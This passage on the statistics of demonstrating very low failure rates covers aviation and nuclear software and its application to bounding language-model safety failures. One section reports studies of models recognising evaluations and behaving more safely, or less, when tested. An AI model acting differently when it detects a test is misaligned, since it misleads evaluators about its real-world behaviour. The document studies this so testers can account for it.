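Finally, the tester needs a *record that others can check*. Ladkin and Littlewood require the record to contain every failure, including any hidden by another fault, because the formula uses the number of actual failures, noticed or not. Chu and colleagues kept time-stamped files of each test's inputs and outputs, so they could go back to the late signals and look for a cause. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars, so outsiders can check at least part of Waymo's count. If an AI developer publishes only the number of prompts and the resulting bound, outsiders cannot find failures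 that the judge missed.

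## What do those industries do when the required rate is too low to test?

For airliners, regulators ask for a failure rate too low for any realistic test to confirm. In its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says each type of catastrophic failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour, or less. The FAA counts a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

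The target is so low because airline fleets fly so many hours. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, each with a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's lifetime would be about one, or about ten if each rate were 10^-8.

By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one system running continuously, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

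### Why more testing does not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long such tests would take. They assumed a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or 10^-10 per hour, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's target. The table shows the average wait for the first failure of a system that only just meets their target.

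| Copies tested at once | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Demonstrating the required rate with 95% confidence would take a failure-free test about three times as long as these averages. Even for the FAA's looser target, 10,000 copies would have to run for 34 years. Butler and Finelli thought that test budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

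Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in service. At a tenth of a second per test, the average wait would be about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour and 16 days for one that receives one a month. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

*Reliability-growth models*, which predict a program's failure rate from the failures of its earlier versions, still require a long wait. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after one correction to 0.00077 after six. At ten inputs a second, their target corresponds to 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, which the fitted curve reaches after 23 corrections. Testers would first have to find the 23rd fault, which at its predicted rate would take about 10^14 inputs, or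 340,000 years of running. For five other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the fitted curves hold far beyond the data.

Real systems do contain faults this hard to detect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

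### Why separately written versions fail together

Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and use the majority output for each input. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail on the same input about three times in 10^12. With one input a second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. If the versions do not fail independently, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

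John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 7 in 10,000 inputs on average, and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers confirmed the result.

Part of the explanation is that programmers make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini point to another cause. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the input is more likely to be hard and the next version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs is hard, and each version independently fails on half the hard inputs and never on the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 2,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 4 million, but they actually fail together on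 1 in 4,000.

Tests cannot establish that versions fail independently at the rates aviation needs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would be hundreds of times more common than independence implies, yet a test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing none.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that writing several versions still makes a system somewhat more reliable than writing one. People disagree about how much improvement to assume, but nobody can justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities together.

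### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failures. They assumed a constant failure rate and a uniform prior, to represent an observer with little prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. It has a 95% chance of surviving the next 53. It would need to have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of surviving another billion.

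Someone with a more optimistic prior can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that strength comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In the less extreme of their two worked cases, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

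Similar reasoning applies to development methods. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n previous projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%. This assumes we know that all ten systems met the target, which nobody can establish until the systems have been in use for a long time.

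Some complex systems turn out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. They argue that engineers could not have known the switches were this reliable until they had been in use for a long time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their argument about 20 years after first submitting it and thought that it still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. The whole protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, while the one proposed for the British EPR needed 10^-9. They also wrote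 that the lowest failure probability that can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence its developers can collect, and objected to the common reading of their paper that nobody can ever show one below 10^-4 or 10^-5 for software.

### What engineers rely on instead

The FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that any single component could fail during any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. Designers therefore add backup systems, keep them physically separate, and install monitors that alert the crew to a failure.

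Redundancy lets engineers reach a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by combining failures that are common enough to measure directly. In an FAA example, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which may have gone unnoticed before the flight. If the hidden failure is present with probability 1 in 1,000 and the other occurs at a rate of 10^-6 per hour, the combined rate is 10^-9 per hour. Multiplying the two numbers is reasonable for wear and electrical breakdown in well-separated equipment, but not for a design error that both channels share.

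The aviation industry relies on *development assurance* to control design errors. The FAA accepts that complex systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively, so developers follow a controlled process for writing requirements, checking that they are complete, and verifying that the design meets them. The process is stricter when a failure would be more dangerous. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the aviation software standard DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for level D, three levels lower.

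Completing all 71 objectives does not give a failure rate. An earlier edition of the standard set no numerical requirements for software errors because its drafters had no estimation method they could trust. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this an evasion because, if the limit of 10^-9 came from an analysis of acceptable risk, it should cover every cause of a catastrophe, including design errors. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who was responsible for avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

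Some engineers oppose assigning probabilities to design errors and want stricter development practices instead. Others have used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the existing rules, arguing that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that the two camps cannot settle which practices are better without asking how often systems that pass each one later fail. Hardly anyone had collected that data. For instance, Littlewood and Strigini had found no records of how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

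Engineers can also design the plant or vehicle so that its software does not have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software, so a lower overall figure had to come from separate protection systems. Sizewell B has a simpler hardware system beside its software-based one, which let regulators accept the weaker claim for the software without giving up the target for the plant.

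### Combining prior confidence with tests

During the debate over Sizewell B, some experts seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident the failure probability was below 10^-4, they could safely treat it as 10^-3. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when such reasoning is valid. In the paper's method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, the expert gives only a failure probability y and a remaining doubt x that the true value is higher, rather than a full prior distribution. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement.

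Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below 10^-5. Then y = 0.00001 and x = 0.01. In the worst case, the system fails with a probability of exactly 10^-5 if the engineer is right, and on every demand if not. The expected failure probability is

x + y − xy = 0.01001,

or about 1 in 100. The 1% of doubt contributes almost all of it. By the same formula, the Sizewell experts would have needed to be 99.91% sure of 10^-4 before they could treat the failure probability as 10^-3.

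A modest number of tests helps enormously, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. Let z be the failure probability if the engineer is wrong. The chance that the engineer is right and the system passes n tests is A = (1 − x)(1 − y)^n. The chance that the engineer is wrong and the system still passes them is B = x(1 − z)^n. After n demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is the largest value, over all possible z, of

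(A × y + B × z) / (A + B).

A very high z would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a very low one would add little to the expected failure probability, so the worst value lies in between. For n = 1,000, it is about 0.00101, roughly 1/n. A system with that failure probability would pass all 1,000 tests 36% of the time, so passing them all reduces the doubt from 1% to about 0.37%. The expected failure probability is then 0.9963 × 0.00001 + 0.0037 × 0.00101, or about 1.4 × 10^-5.

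The next table gives the formula's results for two engineers, one 99% sure and the other 90% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000.

| Demands without a failure | Worst case per 100,000 demands, 99% sure | Worst case per 100,000 demands, 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 1.4 |

After 1,000 demands without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 300 per 100,000. The much lower figures in the table are expected values, not upper bounds, and they depend on the engineer's initial confidence. The tests mainly rule out a terrible system, and the rest of the result comes from the engineer's initial belief. If the engineer had no good reason to be 99% sure, the result of 1.4 is worthless.

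The figure never falls below y, however many tests the system passes, because the most pessimistic prior puts all the favourable probability at y. The formula applies only to the next demand. Bishop and colleagues warn against using its result to calculate the chance of surviving many demands, since a different prior may be the worst one for that calculation. Like the rule of three, the method assumes that the tests are representative of real demands and that the judge makes no mistakes.

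### The chance of having no faults at all

A simple program may contain no faults that could cause a dangerous failure. The probability of this is its *probability of perfection*, also called its probability of fault-freeness. Rushby and colleagues give the chance of surviving n independent demands as

P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n,

where P is the probability of perfection and f is the failure probability per demand if the program does have faults. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If P is 0.9, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, no matter how long it runs. Reaching the same 90% over 10,000 demands without any chance of perfection would require a failure probability of about 10^-5.

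This can make a clean record stronger evidence of future survival. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) derives the lowest possible chance of future survival across all values of f. If P was 0.5 before testing, a system that has survived t demands has at least an 83% chance of surviving another t. If P was 0.9, the chance is at least 97%. Under Littlewood and Strigini's uniform prior, it is only 50%.

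Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation certification works in practice. Completing the objectives of DO-178C makes perfection more likely but doesn't give a failure rate. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, while the flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. But regulators initially need enough confidence only for the first six months with a few aircraft, not for the type's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, regulators have more evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

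The weak point is the value of P. Rushby and colleagues suggested estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives target, or by counting the programs in service that have never failed that way. They proposed this as an experiment, not as something regulators already do. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can raise P, but the proof may contain an error or the specification may omit something important.

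A single failure also invalidates the argument, because the probability that the program is perfect drops to zero. A cautious assessor then has to assume that the program may be quite unreliable. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this appropriate, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, people normally take it out of service and investigate.

### Which of these work for a language model?

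A language model that uses ordinary sampling cannot be perfect, because it gives every token a probability above zero and therefore gives some probability to every harmful output that fits within the length limit. Even if that probability is far too small to matter, P in the survival formula is zero and the guaranteed minimum disappears. Decoding rules that make some tokens impossible could restore that minimum, but only if they block every harmful output.

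Strigini and Povyakalo's idea of *quasi-fault-freeness* is a better fit. They replaced a failure probability of zero with one very close to zero, because engineers can never be certain that earlier products were faultless. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model's failure probability is at most 10^-12 per use. The chance of a billion independent uses without a failure is then at least 0.9 × (1 − 10^-12)^1,000,000,000, or 89.9%. For a trillion uses, this lower bound falls to 33%. The developer still needs a reason for the 90%. An avionics company could cite similar products that ran for years without failing. The evidence on language models is less encouraging, since the small models that Angell and colleagues sampled gave harmful outputs to many of the harmful requests within 10,000 attempts.

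Conservative Bayesian inference can be applied to AI models without changing its mathematics, as long as the test prompts are drawn at random from real use. It does not require anyone to believe that failure is impossible. The difficulty is again justifying the initial confidence. If the previous version of a model handled 460,000 representative requests without a failure, its developer would have a 99% upper confidence bound of 10^-5 on its failure probability. The developer could not simply assume the same 99% confidence for the new version, because retraining may have changed its behavior. If that doubt reduces the confidence to 90%, the worst-case expected failure probability after 1,000 clean trials of the new version rises from 1.4 to 4.9 in 100,000.

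Redundant copies of a model help less than their average failure rate suggests. Suppose a product samples two answers to each prompt and fails only if both are failures. If the model fails with probability 0.0001 on every prompt, both answers fail once in 100 million uses. If it instead fails 10% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, the average is the same, but both answers fail once in 100,000 uses. The two draws are independent for any given prompt, but the copies share the same weights, so the same prompts are difficult for both. With greedy decoding, the second answer would in principle repeat the first, so there would be no gain.

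Using a different model for the second answer may reduce the overlap. But two models trained on much of the same text may well struggle with the same prompts, so testers would have to measure how often both fail. To show that both fail less than once in a billion uses, they would again need about 3 billion trials with no joint failure.

Gradually releasing a model to more users resembles the way airlines introduce a new aircraft, but it gives less assurance because it can't rely on there being some chance that the model never fails. With a uniform prior on its failure rate, a model that has handled 30,000 requests without a failure has a 0.3% chance of handling the next 10 million without one. A gradual release still limits the harm if a failure shows up early.

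Development assurance is hard to apply to the model itself. Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program to a requirement, but training produces billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote to meet a particular requirement. Engineers can still apply development assurance to the ordinary software around the model, so the British nuclear approach of not relying on one complex component is the easiest to adopt. For example, a hospital could pass every drug dose that a model recommends through a short program that rejects anything above a fixed maximum. Engineers might be able to verify that program well enough to argue that it is probably perfect, and the model would then no longer need a one-in-a-billion rate of extreme overdoses. The program would not catch a dose that is below the maximum but wrong for the patient, and no similarly simple check exists for harmful advice in free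 text.

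## Which assumptions must hold for a bound to be valid?

After 30,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 0.01%. This figure is correct only if the tester drew the inputs from real use, ran independent trials, judged each one correctly, did not repeat the whole test until it produced no failures, and tested the version that people will use. The constructed examples below show how much the bound can change when one of these assumptions fails.

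| What went wrong | 95% bound after 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% |
| The test left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use | 1.01% |
| The model recognised 80% of the trials as tests and never failed in those | 0.05% |
| The tester sampled 100 prompts 300 times each | 2.95% |
| The judge missed one failure in five | 0.0125% |
| The tester allowed ten attempts at a clean run | 0.01%, but with 60% confidence |
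| Only the last 1,000 trials used the current version | 0.3% |

### Inputs drawn from real use

The *operational profile* is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. A test bounds the failure probability only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that this distribution must be identical to the operational profile, not just similar. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. In this mode it displays its internal data and stops doing its normal job. The maker's operating records leave out such sessions, and a customer may not know that the mode exists. If one input in 1,000 in the customer's plant happens to be that combination, the failure probability there is at least 0.1%, no matter how long the maker's software has run without a recorded failure.

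The possible error depends on how much the test requests differ from those in real use. If the test omits a share d of real requests, all of them could fail, so the bound must rise by almost d. Including some requests too rarely causes less error than omitting them. If no kind of request is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the true failure probability is at most three times the failure probability on the test distribution.

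Because of this requirement, Ladkin and Littlewood object to simply looking up operating hours in Annex D, and they rejected the client's logs of 100 million failure-free hours of operating-system use. An operating system's behavior can depend on everything it has received since it started, so they treat all the inputs between start-up and shutdown, with their timing, as a single input. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice, so they don't see how anyone could show that the logged ones will recur in the new application.

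This is stricter than statistically necessary. A random sample of runs from the new application would support a bound even if no sequence recurred, just as an opinion poll can describe people who were not interviewed. But the client had only logs from earlier use.

Even records from the right place can miss a condition that has not yet arisen. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

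Developers of language models can approximate the operational profile by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, keeps the opening part of each, has the new model write the next response, and counts the undesirable responses. OpenAI tried the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 it made its predictions before seeing the outcome. The predictions were more accurate than those from conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behavior.

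The match is still imperfect because OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and because the earlier model wrote the assistant's side of each opening. People may also use a new model for tasks they never gave the old one.

Outsiders do not have these conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI found that it predicted the rates of undesirable behavior in real use to within a factor of about three on average for three recent models. A tester who draws prompts from WildChat might therefore treat a bound of 0.01% as roughly 0.03%. This adjustment may be too small, because three is an average and some predictions were further off.

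### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, so prompts that look typical to the tester can still produce atypical behavior.

Many models can distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one (guessing would give 50%). Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

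The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it less likely to remark that it was being tested, it misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on the benchmark answers of several openly available models.

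Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that, on a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of instruction-following rather than as a test of its boundaries. A bound from such a test could be too high or too low.

For a safety bound, the damaging case is a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the trials and never fails in those. Only the remaining (1 − r) × n trials can reveal a failure, so the 95% bound becomes

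3 / ((1 − r) × n).

If r is 80%, the bound is five times higher. If r is 100%, the test gives no bound at all.

Testers do not know r. They can count how often a model mentions being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) puts the rate of such mentions at roughly 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests. If the model recognised only those trials as tests, the bound would rise by about a tenth. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may act more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even when they never mention being evaluated.

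*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Replaying real conversations should make a model less likely to recognise a test, because the prompts contain fewer signs of one. In OpenAI's study, the estimated rate at which models suspected a test during replay was much closer to the rate in real use.

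### Independent trials

The bound remains valid even if some prompts are much more likely to cause failures than others, as long as the tester draws a new prompt from the operational profile for every output. Before its prompt is drawn, each trial has the same probability of failure, which is the average failure probability p. The draws are independent, so the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, as the rule of three assumes.

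Many testers instead take a limited set of prompts and sample each one repeatedly. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts at random from real use and samples 300 outputs for each, with no failures. If 3% of all real prompts *always* cause a failure, a set of 100 prompts still has a 4.8% chance of containing none of them, and all 30,000 outputs would then be clean. The test can't exclude such a model at 95% confidence. The valid upper bound is

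1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%,

which is about 300 times the 0.01% that the rule of three gives for 30,000 trials. The number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Prompts that always fail are the worst case, because sampling them again gives no information beyond the first output. If a bad prompt fails only some of the time, the extra outputs help reveal it. In the next table, every bad prompt has the same failure probability and all other prompts are safe.

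| Failure probability of a bad prompt | Largest share of bad prompts the test allows | Largest average failure probability the test allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| 10% | 2.95% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 0.031% |
| 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.011% |
| 0.01% | Nearly 100% | 0.010% |

The naive bound is about right only in the last two rows, where a bad prompt fails so rarely that 300 outputs would usually include no failures. Even the 2.95% bound requires randomly sampled prompts. If the tester wrote the 100 prompts, the run gives no bound on the failure probability in real use.

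Survey statisticians describe the loss of information from such clusters with the *design effect*,

1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the results of two outputs to the same prompt. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would estimate the failure rate equally well. If ρ is 0, the 30,000 outputs are worth 30,000 trials. If ρ is 1, they are worth 100.

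When a few prompts are bad and the rest are safe, ρ is close to the failure probability of a bad prompt. Assistant B, from the earlier example, fails 10% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, so its ρ is about 0.1. With 100 random prompts sampled 300 times each, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.1, or about 31, and the 30,000 outputs are equivalent to about 970 independent trials. Assistant B has a 90% chance of passing all 30,000 trials in this design, compared with 5% if every trial uses a fresh prompt.

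Testers usually estimate ρ from the results, but a run without failures contains no information about it. Every tested prompt has zero failures, whether the model never fails or always fails on prompts the test missed. The tester therefore has to take ρ from another source, such as an earlier version that did fail, and justify the choice. Otherwise the only safe value is 1, which means counting prompts instead of outputs. The same problem arises when 30,000 prompts come from 100 templates or 100 users.

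### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a mistake in one step often causes mistakes in later steps. The simplest solution is to count the whole task as a single trial. The steps within a task can then depend on each other in any way, because only the tasks have to be independent.

Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same idea to software that remembers earlier inputs. They count everything between two resets as one input, provided each reset returns the software to a known starting state. An agent that keeps notes between tasks does not meet this condition. Daniels and Tudor show how retained state can make a bound misleading, using a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails on run 65,536, when the counter overflows. A tester who stopped one run earlier would compute a 95% upper bound of about 0.005% on the failure probability,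 even though the next run was certain to fail.

Developers often prefer to test each component separately and multiply the success rates, which requires the components to fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, using 18,000 tasks that one agent handed over to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but the researchers could not confirm that choosing one from a different company reduced it further.

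Suppose each of two agents fails on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both fail on about 9.5%, so a backup agent barely helps. When a chain needs both agents to succeed, assuming independence is too pessimistic, because the chain succeeds on about 89.5% of tasks rather than 81%.

The chance that at least one step in a chain fails is never more than the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, however the failures depend on each other. Tests of the individual steps can therefore be used to bound the chain's failure probability without assuming independence. The bound may be uninformative when failures are common, since four steps that each fail 25% of the time add up to 100%. It is only slightly loose when failures are rare. Four steps that each fail 1% of the time give a bound of 4%, compared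 with 3.94% if the failures were independent.

If a tester computes a 95% bound for each of ten steps, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident in all ten, the tester needs 99.5% confidence in each, which raises each bound from 3/n to 5.3/n after n trials without a failure. With 30,000 such trials per step, the bound for the whole chain is 0.18%. This bound also requires testing each step on the inputs that earlier steps actually produce, including their mistakes.

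### A judge that makes mistakes

Few judges of free text catch every failure and raise no false alarms, and the two kinds of error have opposite effects.

A bound that ignores missed failures is too low. If a judge catches a share c of the failures and raises no false alarms, it flags outputs at a rate of c × p, where p is the failure probability. If it flags none of n outputs, the upper bound on c × p is 3/n, so the upper bound on p is 3/(c × n). For a judge that catches 80% of failures, this corrected bound is 25% higher than 3/n.

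The catch rate can be much lower for some failures than for others. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on records of agents' work that contained known faults. A judge that looked only at the outcome caught 34% of the cases where the agent used the wrong tool, while judges that examined each step caught all of them. With the outcome-only judge, the bound on wrong-tool failures would be about three times too low. If a judge never notices a type of failure, trials with no detected failures give no bound on how often that type occurs.

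False alarms push the measured rate up. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.01%, and the judge catches 80% of failures but also wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. In 30,000 trials, the judge would, on average, catch 2.4 of 3 real failures and flag 30 good outputs. A model that never fails would also get about 30 flags, and chance could easily add or remove five. If the tester counts all 32 flags as failures, the 95% bound is 0.14%, which is safe but 14 times the true value.

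If the judge's error rates are known, a formula from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models. In terms of failures it reads

p = (r − f) / (c − f),

where r is the share of outputs that the judge flags, c is its catch rate and f is its false-alarm rate. In the example, r is 0.108%, and the formula returns (0.00108 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), or 0.01%.

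The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so f has to be known very accurately. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.003% would require labelling about 1.1 million good outputs by hand. Labelling 30,000 random outputs and finding no failures would give a bound of 0.01% without any judge.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass mark for the share of flagged outputs, which they lower to allow for the uncertainty in c and f. This works for common failures, and one of their main simulations used a limit of 25%. But with a limit of 0.01%, 30,000 judged outputs and an f of 0.1% estimated from 1,000 good outputs, the pass mark is below zero, so no model could pass. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest the Clopper-Pearson method as a possible remedy.

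When failures are rare, it takes much less work for people to check every output that the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 32 outputs, and their checks would remove the false alarms. The tester then needs to estimate only the catch rate, which requires a collection of known failures. Suppose the judge catches 40 of 50 known failures, and people reject every flag from the 30,000 trials. If the tester splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two estimates, the catch rate is at least 66% and the bound on p is 0.019%, nearly twice the bound with a perfect judge.

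This calculation assumes that the known failures resemble the ones the model would produce in use. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates depend on the records it reads, so testers cannot in general apply rates measured on one agent to another. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased under some differences between the labelled outputs and the tested ones. These claims are compatible because the correction works if failures are only more or less common in the new outputs, but not if they are of a kind that the judge misses more often.

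One way to avoid the assumption is to have people read a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. But if they read 3,000 and find no failures, the resulting bound on missed failures is no better than 0.1% of the passed outputs.

### Stopping rules and repeated attempts

A model with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the tester starts again after each failed attempt and allows ten attempts, the chance of at least one clean run is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With more attempts, this chance approaches 1 for any model that sometimes works. If the tester reports only the clean run, the reported 95% bound would still be 0.001.

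Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how long to retest software after it fails a test and engineers fix the fault. The question arose in discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection software, whose owner had agreed to a test that would show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Restarting the count of successes from zero discards the evidence from the failure along with the earlier successes, so it is less cautious than it seems. Software that fails on its tenth demand is probably less reliable than its owner thought, and may remain so after the fault is fixed.

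Littlewood and Wright therefore keep all demands and failures in the calculation. With a uniform prior, they get the following totals for the same target.

| Failures so far | Total demands needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |
| 4 | 11,600 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the software must pass another 5,635 demands, more than in the original test. If it comes on demand 4,602, just before the end, the software must pass another 2,033. Restarting the count requires fewer further demands than this rule if the failure comes before demand 2,033, and more if it comes later. A cautious tester could use whichever requirement is longer. Neither rule accounts for a fix that introduces a worse fault.

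The totals in the table follow from the prior and do not limit the risk of a wrong result as a fixed test does. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has a 1% chance of passing with no failures. If the tester may continue after the first failure, the system's total chance of passing rises to 1.6%. Each further row adds to that chance, and with unlimited testing the system would eventually pass.

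*Sequential* methods control this risk however often the tester looks at the results. One of them, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, works like a bet against the claim that the model fails at least once in 1,000 trials. The tester

1. starts with a stake of 1;
2. multiplies it by 0.9995/0.999 after each pass and by 0.5 after each failure;
3. rejects the claim if the stake reaches 20.

If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop or continue at any time and still have 95% confidence. Without failures, the test takes 5,987 trials, twice as many as the fixed test, and each failure adds about 1,400 trials. These multipliers suit a model that fails about once in 2,000 trials. For a model that fails once in 10,000, multipliers of 0.9999/0.999 and 0.1 are better. The test then takes 3,327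 trials without failures, but each failure adds about 2,560.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use bets of this kind for systems of several agents, partly because the method does not need independent trials. The claim being tested only has to imply that each trial has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, given everything that happened before. Rejecting it therefore shows only that the failure probability was below 1 in 1,000 at some point in the test, not necessarily at the end.

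A single run that ends at its first failure needs no such correction. The tester may stop at any point before then and use the ordinary zero-failure bound. This bound is too low only if the model completes enough trials without a failure for the bound to drop below its true failure probability, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The correction becomes necessary when the tester continues after a failure or begins a new run.

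Testers must also decide in advance what counts as a failure. If they track 20 kinds of failure, as OpenAI did, and want all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the bound for each kind with no failures in n trials rises from 3/n to about 6/n.

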